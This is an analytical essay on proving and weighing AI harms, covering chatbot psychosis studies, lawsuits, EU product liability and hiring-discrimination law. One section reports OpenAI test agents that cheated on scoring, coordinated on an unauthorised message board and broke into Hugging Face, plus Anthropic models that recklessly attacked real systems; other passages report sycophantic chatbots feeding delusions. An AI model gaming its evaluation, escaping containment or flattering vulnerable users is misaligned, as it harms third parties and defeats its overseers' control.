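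There may also be no correct way to divide the harm between design and use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerabilities interact with features of the chatbot, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The made-up figures below give the number of users per 100,000 who develop delusions in a year.

| Users | Neutral chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
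|---|---|---|
| Less vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 10 | 40 |

Making the chatbot neutral would prevent 30 of the 40 cases in the bottom right-hand corner (75%). If those users had been less vulnerable, 38 of the cases (95%) would not have happened. The two shares add up to 170% because most of the cases needed both causes, so the percentage of the harm that is design-dependent has no meaningful value. A regulator would do better to ask how many cases a different design would have prevented, since the provider can change the chatbot but not its users' medical histories.

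### What trials have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

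People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation. Someone who grew lonelier during the month might have talked to the chatbot more as a result.

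The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people, but Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the research questions they registered in advance, which were about differences between types of chatbot and types of conversation. The trial was not designed to establish whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

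Even the randomised comparisons are hard to interpret. For a given amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voices also made people use the chatbot for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

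A British trial isolated one design feature more cleanly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activations. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk with these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

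The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised their interest in future AI companionship by a similar amount. But they had no discernible effect on mental health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. Letting the model remember earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes, so the model's default manner may matter more than its adaptation to the user, at least in short conversations.

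Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more as the month went on while liking it less, which they treated as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Their figures imply that about 25% of people with a warm version did, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. The evidence for this difference is modest (one-sided p = 0.025).

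These percentages also give the chance that the design was responsible in a single case. If *R*₁ is the rate with the warm version and *R*₀ the rate with the cold one, and warmth protected nobody, the chance is:

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) ÷ *R*₁ ≈ (25 − 21) ÷ 25 ≈ 1 in 6

The warm design would therefore have caused about 4 cases per 100 users. But without other evidence about a particular user, a court could not find that the design more likely than not caused that person's case. The probability passes 50% only when the design more than doubles the rate of cases. A regulator can act on the difference in rates, so it can respond to a smaller effect than an individual victim can prove.

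*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

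*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reported earlier experiments in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more willing to return to the chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it is giving users what they want, but the effect depends just as much on the chatbot's design.

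A 21-day trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared a companion chatbot with word games. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But the trial had only 183 participants, which gave it roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

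None of these trials could have measured the harms that have led to lawsuits. Suppose 30 people in 100,000 develop a first psychosis each year, and a chatbot doubles this rate. Researchers would need to follow about 78,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to include vulnerable people, and it would be hard to justify giving them a chatbot that might make them ill.

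### Hospital records and case reports

To study rare harms, researchers have mostly searched medical records. A Danish team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost. Aarhus University's *New research* reported that chatbot use seemed to have had bad consequences for 38 patients, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The senior researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the increase in cases, and that many more cases had probably gone undetected.

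Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a hospital system in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened, and sorted these cases by the chatbot's role.

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| It worsened symptoms the patient already had | 18 |
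| It became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| It set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of the defined roles | 1 |

If these classifications are right, chatbots worsen an existing illness much more often than they start one. Worsening an illness may still be serious harm. For 17 of the 28 patients, this was the first psychotic episode, so they may have been using the chatbot at a time when someone else could have persuaded them to see a doctor.

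Bergson and colleagues also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. But more people were using chatbots by then, and more doctors thought to ask about them. The researchers acknowledged that their study design could not establish causation.

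They were less careful in claiming that their prevalence figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Their figure is a share of psychiatric patients whose notes mention a chatbot, while OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users, so the similarity is weak evidence for either figure.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, treats these studies as proof of causation. It says that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers made a much weaker claim, that they had found notes compatible with harm. A regulator who counted such entries would be counting causal judgements that nobody had checked.

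Individual case reports contain more detail, including chat logs, but the patients usually had several problems at once. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, described a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, any of which might point to a physical illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concluded that evidence of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is right if "establish" means "prove", but doctors often have to make decisions without proof and have methods for doing so.

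### Grading a single case

When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, assessors seldom know for certain whether the medicine was the cause. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, grades how likely this is, using categories that include certain, probable, possible and unlikely. A Canadian scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 makes a similar judgement by scoring the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable cause, 1 to 4 as a possible cause, and 0 or less as a doubtful cause.

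The British man's case shows how the scale might work for AI. The table scores it twice, first with the chatbot as the suspected cause of his mania and then with the drugs he had taken. The table omits four questions that score 0 in both columns, which are about placebos, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions.

| Question | Points available | Chatbot | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
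| Did the illness follow the exposure? | Yes 2, no −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Did he improve once the exposure stopped? | Yes 1, no 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Did the illness return on re-exposure? | Yes 2, no −1, not tried 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | Yes −1, no 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the illness? | Yes 1, no 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **4** |

Both totals mean "possible", although Shah and Morrin thought the drugs were the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The scale is poor at distinguishing the drugs' effect from the chatbot's here because the patient was exposed to both in the same week and lost access to both at about the same time. In hospital he also slept and took the antipsychotic olanzapine, so his recovery does not show what caused his mania. The chatbot's score of 3 is probably too high, since the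 conversation in the transcript began after he had taken the drugs, when his mania may have already started.

The question about other causes matters most. If an assessor decided that neither the chatbot nor an underlying illness could have caused the mania on its own, they would give the drugs 2 points instead of −1, which would raise the drugs' total to 7, or "probable".

The chatbot's role in the man's refusal of treatment might be easier to establish. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him, and the transcript contains such advice. This is better evidence than most claims about chatbots have, because it connects a particular message to a particular decision. But manic patients often refuse treatment anyway, and he declined the drug again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT. The chatbot probably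 contributed to the first refusal, but he might well have refused without it.

Re-exposure is the most informative test of whether a medicine caused a reaction, though doctors rarely try it deliberately when the reaction was dangerous. Sometimes it happens without their planning it. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman whose psychosis cleared in hospital and returned three months later. She had continued to use chatbots intensively, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, either of which could also explain the relapse. UCSF's *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026) reports that she had several risk factors but no history of psychosis, and that one of her doctors there preferred the term "AI-associated psychosis".

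AI assessors have one advantage over drug assessors, because they can retest the product without exposing the patient to it again. After he recovered, the British man gave the same prompt to a different language model, either another version or one from another company, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. This shows that a safer reply was possible, though not that the other model would have kept him well. An AI version of the scale could award points if the provider's own model reliably repeats the harmful reply and a reasonable alternative design does not.

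### What the lawsuits have to prove

In most American courts, a plaintiff has to show that a product was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause. A psychiatrist told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of the woman's psychosis, which is a good medical point but would not by itself defeat a lawsuit.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods, and that it had done so because of how OpenAI designed it. That November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it by breaking its terms of use.

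OpenAI's argument about the user's earlier suicidal thoughts concerns specific causation, or whether the system caused this particular death, because he might have died anyway. Its argument about his alleged misuse concerns whose conduct accounts for the death, and it is weaker if OpenAI could have foreseen that teenagers in distress would ignore its terms. The messages urging him to seek help could support either side, because they show that the safeguards worked at times, but also that the conversations continued after the system had detected the danger.

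The best-known case against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, is Megan Garcia's October 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply when the design determines which ideas appear. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to it, agreed to settle the case along with several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

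Since then the claims have multiplied. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week in October. The states coordinated their suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages, so the eight complaints are not independent findings. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed three of the private suits, accusing OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health.

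In a suit from late October, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* noted that no court had tested the claim that this contributed to her death. General causation is easier to show here than in the psychosis cases, because doctors have long known that stopping such a drug can bring on dangerous seizures. The dispute will probably be over whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT's schedule, whether a seizure killed her, and how far she was responsible for following the advice.

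### How European law will ease the burden of proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and liability does not depend on the maker's intent or negligence. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

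| What the claimant shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make the claim plausible | It can order the company to disclose relevant evidence |
| The company failed to disclose that evidence | It presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | It presumes a defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | It presumes a defect |
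| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | It presumes a causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | It presumes whichever is in doubt, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one fits AI particularly well, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

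Suppose a French family claims that a chatbot launched in 2027 made their son psychotic. If the chat log is alarming enough to make the claim plausible, a court could order the provider to produce its test results and its record of which version he used. This would remove much of the difficulty of proving a defect in a product that changes every few weeks. The provider also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce after the sale.

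The family might still lose on causation. If the defect is sycophancy, the court has to decide whether psychosis is "typical" of it, and the evidence from Denmark and Tennessee does not settle that. The provider could also rebut the presumption by showing that the son had taken drugs known to cause psychosis. Although the directive reduces what a claimant has to prove about a particular product, the family would still lack research establishing whether chatbots cause psychosis at all.

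Under the directive, a provider whose defective product causes harm owes the same compensation even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, but a court may reduce the amount if the injured person was also at fault. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a job applicant's loss of an interview or a newspaper's loss of readers.

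### Who counts as having misused a system

Companies often blame harm on misuse, so people who record incidents need a consistent way to identify misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook takes its idea of intended purpose from the AI Act. The coder, in practice a language model, first states in one clause what the provider presents as the system's purpose. It then classifies the use that led to the harm as within that purpose, misuse or unclear. Harm from a system's errors, bias or design counts as within purpose. For misuse, the coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.

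Applying these rules to some examples shows what the labels mean.

| Example | Likely code |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot agrees with a user's delusions | Within purpose |
| A man undresses a colleague's photograph with an app sold for that | Within purpose |
| He does the same with a general photo editor | Misuse by a user |
| A lonely teenager confides in a homework tutor, which gives dangerous advice | Misuse by a user |

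The label does not measure blame. The man with the nudification app used the product as intended, but he still behaved appallingly, and the teenager did nothing wrong. Under these rules, OpenAI's description of Adam Raine's conversations as misuse would be doubtful, because people use a general chatbot to talk about almost anything. OpenAI would reply that its terms of use are part of the product's stated purpose.

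Allmendinger and colleagues told coders not to judge whether misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This makes the coding more consistent, but foreseeability is what a regulator most needs to know about. Without it, a high share of cases coded as misuse might mean that providers could have prevented little of the harm, or that they ignored obvious ways people would use their products.

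The codebook also counts a harm as reported if someone alleges it in a lawsuit or complaint, which is reasonable for a database that aims to miss as little as possible. But when an incident is coded "within purpose" based on a complaint, the provider may still disprove that its system caused the harm.

### The Hugging Face break-in

When a chatbot is blamed for harming someone's mental health, the main difficulty is showing that it caused the harm. There is no doubt that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the difficulty there is deciding whose conduct accounts for the break-in.

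Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time and had supposedly isolated them from one another. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used the board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

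No designer intended the break-in, and it was not the task OpenAI had set. It makes little sense to hold the agents responsible, because they cannot pay compensation or change how OpenAI runs its tests. Under the codebook's rules, OpenAI would be both provider and deployer, because a company that tests its own system counts as the deployer. The break-in would probably count as within purpose, since OpenAI was using the agents for the test it had planned. The rules have categories for misuse by a deployer, a user or a third party, but none for a system that departs from its task by itself, so the coder would have to record that under the type of risk.

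OpenAI's two roles still matter for preventing another attack. It trained agents that pursued a high score by illegitimate means, then tested them in an environment from which they could reach other people's computers. As in the case of the sycophantic chatbot and the vulnerable user, the harm apparently needed both causes, although here one company controlled them both. Nobody can therefore say what percentage of the harm came from training and what percentage from containment.

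California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and on that test California seems to have a reasonable case. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board to investigate a scoring system. But developers already knew that models cheat on tests, and a company that measures how well agents can break into computers has an obvious reason to worry about which computers they can reach.

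OpenAI might answer that its precautions would have stopped any earlier system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That view makes it harder to fault OpenAI for not having stronger controls, but easier to fault it for running the test at that scale at all.

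The break-ins by Anthropic's models, by contrast, began with a misconfiguration that connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though without trying to conceal their actions. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which were largely pursuing something other than their task, these models were doing what they had been assigned, but on real systems instead of simulated ones. Correct settings would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and a more cautious model might have done so too.

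"Reckless" is a useful description of the models' behaviour, but in law a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and the word should not be used to shift responsibility from a company to its product. If a model continues despite signs that it is attacking a real business, the company built a model that behaves that way, and its engineers should change the training as well as the network settings.

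To learn how much the training contributed, investigators would need more access than METR had. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Drug assessors can rarely run such tests on a patient, who cannot safely take the same drug again or go back and live the same month without it. OpenAI could repeat the July test many times in a sealed environment, with the same agents or with differently trained ones, to find out which changes would have prevented the attack.

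## Weighing harm against benefit, and who does the weighing

Proof that an AI system caused a harm is not enough to show that the harm was excessive. We also need to know what people gained from the system and what would have happened without it. For example, a surgeon who loses 2% of her patients may be excellent if she repairs failing hearts, but dangerous if she does cosmetic nose surgery, because those patients gain less and would almost certainly have lived without the operation.

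The complaint that the Red Cross criteria measured harm without weighing it against military necessity therefore applies to any standard that measures harm alone. For a civilian AI system, harm has to be weighed against the legitimate need the system serves, such as diagnosing an illness, filling a vacancy or keeping a lonely person company. This need is harder to judge than military necessity because chatbots have no single agreed purpose comparable to the one legitimate object of war that states agreed on in 1868.

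The judgment also depends on whose needs count. A companion app that sends wistful messages when users try to leave may earn its company more money, but that income doesn't benefit the users. An employer, however, can cite its own need for competent staff to justify turning applicants away, even though those applicants gain nothing from it.

Lawyers in several fields weigh harm against need in roughly the same order:

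1. The person who objects to a product or practice shows that it causes a harmful effect.
2. The person who wants to keep it shows that it serves a legitimate need.
3. The decision-maker considers whether a less harmful alternative would serve that need.

The ICRC's 1999 proposals had the same elements. An advantage of this form is that it often avoids the question of how much harm a benefit is worth, since nobody has to answer it if a safer design works just as well. When there is no such design, someone still has to answer it.

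### How American law judges a hiring test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had directed the act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lawyers call this liability *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

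Federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to decide when a difference in outcomes deserves attention. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In an article on the rule's limits, Raghavan and Kim gave the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The first rate is about 74% of the second, so the selection method fails the test.

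The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, as some made-up cases show.

| Selected from the two groups | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 and 670 of 1,000 | 74% | Fails | No |
| 9 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 78% | Fails | Easily |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,200 of 10,000 | 84% | Passes | No |

In the last case, 800 more people would have advanced if the groups had done equally well. Hiring software can process applications on this scale, so a large employer could comply with the rule and still have a real and sizeable disparity. To address this, the guidelines also let agencies consider statistical significance.

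Failing the rule does not make a hiring method unlawful. Suppose a warehouse uses software that ranks applicants and marks them down for gaps in employment. It advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 70%. A rejected woman has to prove that the software causes this difference. The employer then has to prove that the software is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It might show that 80% of the people the software ranked highly were still doing the job well after a year, compared with 60% of those it ranked lower. (This evidence has a gap, because the employer can't observe how the people it rejected would have done.)

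The woman can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Perhaps the software works almost as well without the penalty for employment gaps, with 79% of its top candidates succeeding and 45% of women advancing. If she can't find an alternative, the employer wins, however large the disparity. Disparate-impact law has no final stage where a judge decides whether a genuine business need is too small to justify its effect on women.

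The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is thin. In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled that workers had to disprove an employer's justification. Congress reversed that in 1991 and required the employer to prove its justification. This rule is sensible for hiring software because the employer and its supplier hold most of the information about how the software performs.

### The federal retreat since 2025

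A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. In the Office's view, unequal outcomes should matter only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

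That would change every stage of the warehouse case. The woman would need stronger proof that the software itself caused the disparity. The employer would have to show only that the software was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and almost any ranking program better than chance would pass. Any alternative she proposed would have to be equally effective, including in cost. A program that picks good workers 79% of the time instead of 80% might fail for that reason alone, even though it would let many more women through.

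The Office's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results may adjust those results by race. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and the Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The worry is reasonable, since altering a result may be cheaper than validating a test. But employers have always been free to keep a test with very unequal results if they can show that it predicts performance, so the pressure to alter results falls mainly on those who cannot. Lowering the standard of justification until nearly every employer meets it removes that pressure, but it also removes most of the reason to check whether a test works.

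National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. In reply to the opinion, the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, warns in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026) that employers who follow it do so at their own risk, because courts remain bound by the statute and precedent. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

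In July 2026 the EEOC separately proposed to stop collecting demographic data from employers. This may matter more for an effects-based standard, because a later government could restore a legal doctrine quickly but could not easily recover several years of missing data. Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes a statement in which former officials objected that the change would weaken the agency's ability to investigate complaints and deprive employers of early warnings.

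### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software to more than 11,500 organisations, many of which use it to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. According to HR Dive, the answers he received often came quickly and in the middle of the night, which led him to infer that software was rejecting him. Workday replied that it was only a vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let part of the case continue. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent because its tools allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

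In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. That decision required little proof, but courts look more closely after the parties have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The case has now reached that point. In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). She will hear both filings on 9 March 2027.

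Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

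The missing data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but the comparison of employers is weaker than it seems. People join a case like this because employers rejected or ignored them, so their outcomes would look alike whether or not the software had an effect. Comparing how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on would be more informative. Researchers might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates.

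Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about whether the software had an effect and on whom. No court has decided whether employers need the software or could use a fairer version. The Justice Department's opinion does not directly affect the age claim, which falls under a different statute. In June 2026, Lin also let the claims under California law proceed.

### Defective designs and new drugs

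American courts often use a *risk-utility test* to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under an influential 1998 formulation by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Suppose a guard adds $10 to the price of a power saw and prevents one amputation for every 20,000 saws. The guards then cost $200,000 for each amputation prevented. A jury that thinks a hand is worth more than that can find the unguarded saw defective.

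The jury is comparing a saw with a guard to a saw without one, so the maker gains little by proving that saws are useful. In a chatbot case, the jury would likewise compare a flattering version with a less flattering one. In most states the injured person has to prove that the safer design was practical. California's Supreme Court decided in 1978 that once a plaintiff shows the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's rule seems better for AI, because an injured user cannot retrain a model to find out how a different one would have behaved.

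Drug regulators judge the whole product before anyone can sell it. Since 1962, companies have had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Nearly every effective drug harms somebody, so "safe" means in practice that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who will take it. Trials measure benefits and harms in the same people over the same period.

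Whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms can depend on which patients take it. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, yet in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The FDA could not have made that decision just by adding up the harm thalidomide had done.

### An AI companion with a million users

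Suppose a company offers an AI companion to a million people. It has also tested a version that flatters users less, and has estimated the effects each version would have over a year.

| Version | Users who become noticeably less lonely | Users who suffer a serious crisis because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current companion | 200,000 | 500 |
| Less flattering companion | 190,000 | 200 |
| No companion | 0 | 0 |

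The current version helps 400 people for every one it harms, compared with having no companion. Compared with the less flattering version, it helps 10,000 more people and harms 300 more, or about 33 helped for each person harmed. A reviewer could reasonably accept the companion but not the flattery. The company will prefer the comparison with no companion, so the reviewer has to insist on the comparison with the less flattering version.

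The 200,000 is probably the least reliable number in the table. Researchers have so far found little evidence that companions reduce loneliness more than ordinary pastimes do, and users' ratings cannot replace trials. A provider that relies on a benefit ought to prove it as carefully as its critics must prove harm.

Health economists sometimes measure benefits and harms in a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year, equal to one year in full health. If relief from loneliness is worth 0.01 of such a year to each person, the companion's 200,000 users gain 2,000 years. If 30 of the crises end in suicide and each person who dies loses 60 years, the loss is 1,800 years, so the benefit is slightly larger than the harm without counting the other 470 crises. If the relief is worth only 0.005, the users gain 1,000 years and the harm is much larger than the benefit. Probably no one could measure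 the value of feeling less lonely that finely.

The total also doesn't show whether the people harmed are the ones who benefit. A patient who takes a risky drug hopes to gain from it herself, while most of the users who enjoy the companion's flattery will never have a crisis. Each user can be said to accept a small risk for a fair chance of a benefit only if nobody knows in advance who will be harmed and the risks are similar. Suppose 400 of the 500 crises occur among 50,000 users with a history of psychosis. Their risk is 1 in 125, and everyone else's is 1 in 9,500. The company could offer the vulnerable users a different version, much as the FDA restricted thalidomide, but it would have to ask about their medical history, and some would refuse to answer or lie.

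Whether a medical chatbot does more good than harm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 of its users have a medical emergency, and 600 of them would go to hospital without any advice. The chatbot persuades another 250 to go and wrongly reassures 50 who would have gone, so 800 go in all. With a telephone nurse, 900 would have gone. The chatbot is better than nothing but worse than the nurse, so a regulator might reasonably let it advise people who have no nurse to call and require it to refer everyone else to one. An incident database would be misleading here, because the families of the 50 may complain, while the 250 have no reason to report anything.

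### Who should decide

The ICRC could publish its hospital data and recruit doctors to support it, but it could not order a government to do anything. The bodies that might weigh the effects of AI have very different powers.

| Who weighs | What they can examine | What they can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anything it chooses to record | Change or withdraw the product | It profits from the product |
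| Court | Evidence it orders the parties to disclose | Award compensation, and sometimes order changes | It acts years later, on one dispute |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony it demands | Seek an end to unfair or deceptive practices | It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Require safeguards, restrict or withdraw models, and impose fines | These powers cover only general-purpose models |
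| ICRC, in the SIrUS Project | Its own hospital records and published studies | Persuade | Governments could ignore it |

Providers already weigh harm against benefit whenever they decide how often a chatbot should refuse requests. They know the product best and can change it within days. But making a companion chatbot less flattering may put users off and reduce the provider's revenue, while most of the harm from a flattering one falls on people outside the company. This is a good reason to require providers to record their reasoning and not to let them make the final decision.

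A court has no stake in the product, hears both sides and can force a company to disclose what it knows. But litigation can be slow, as the Workday case shows. Jurors also see the person the product injured but not the people it helped, so they could undervalue its benefits. However, an injured person can sue without waiting for an official to act, which matters more in American employment law now that the federal agencies have withdrawn from disparate-impact cases.

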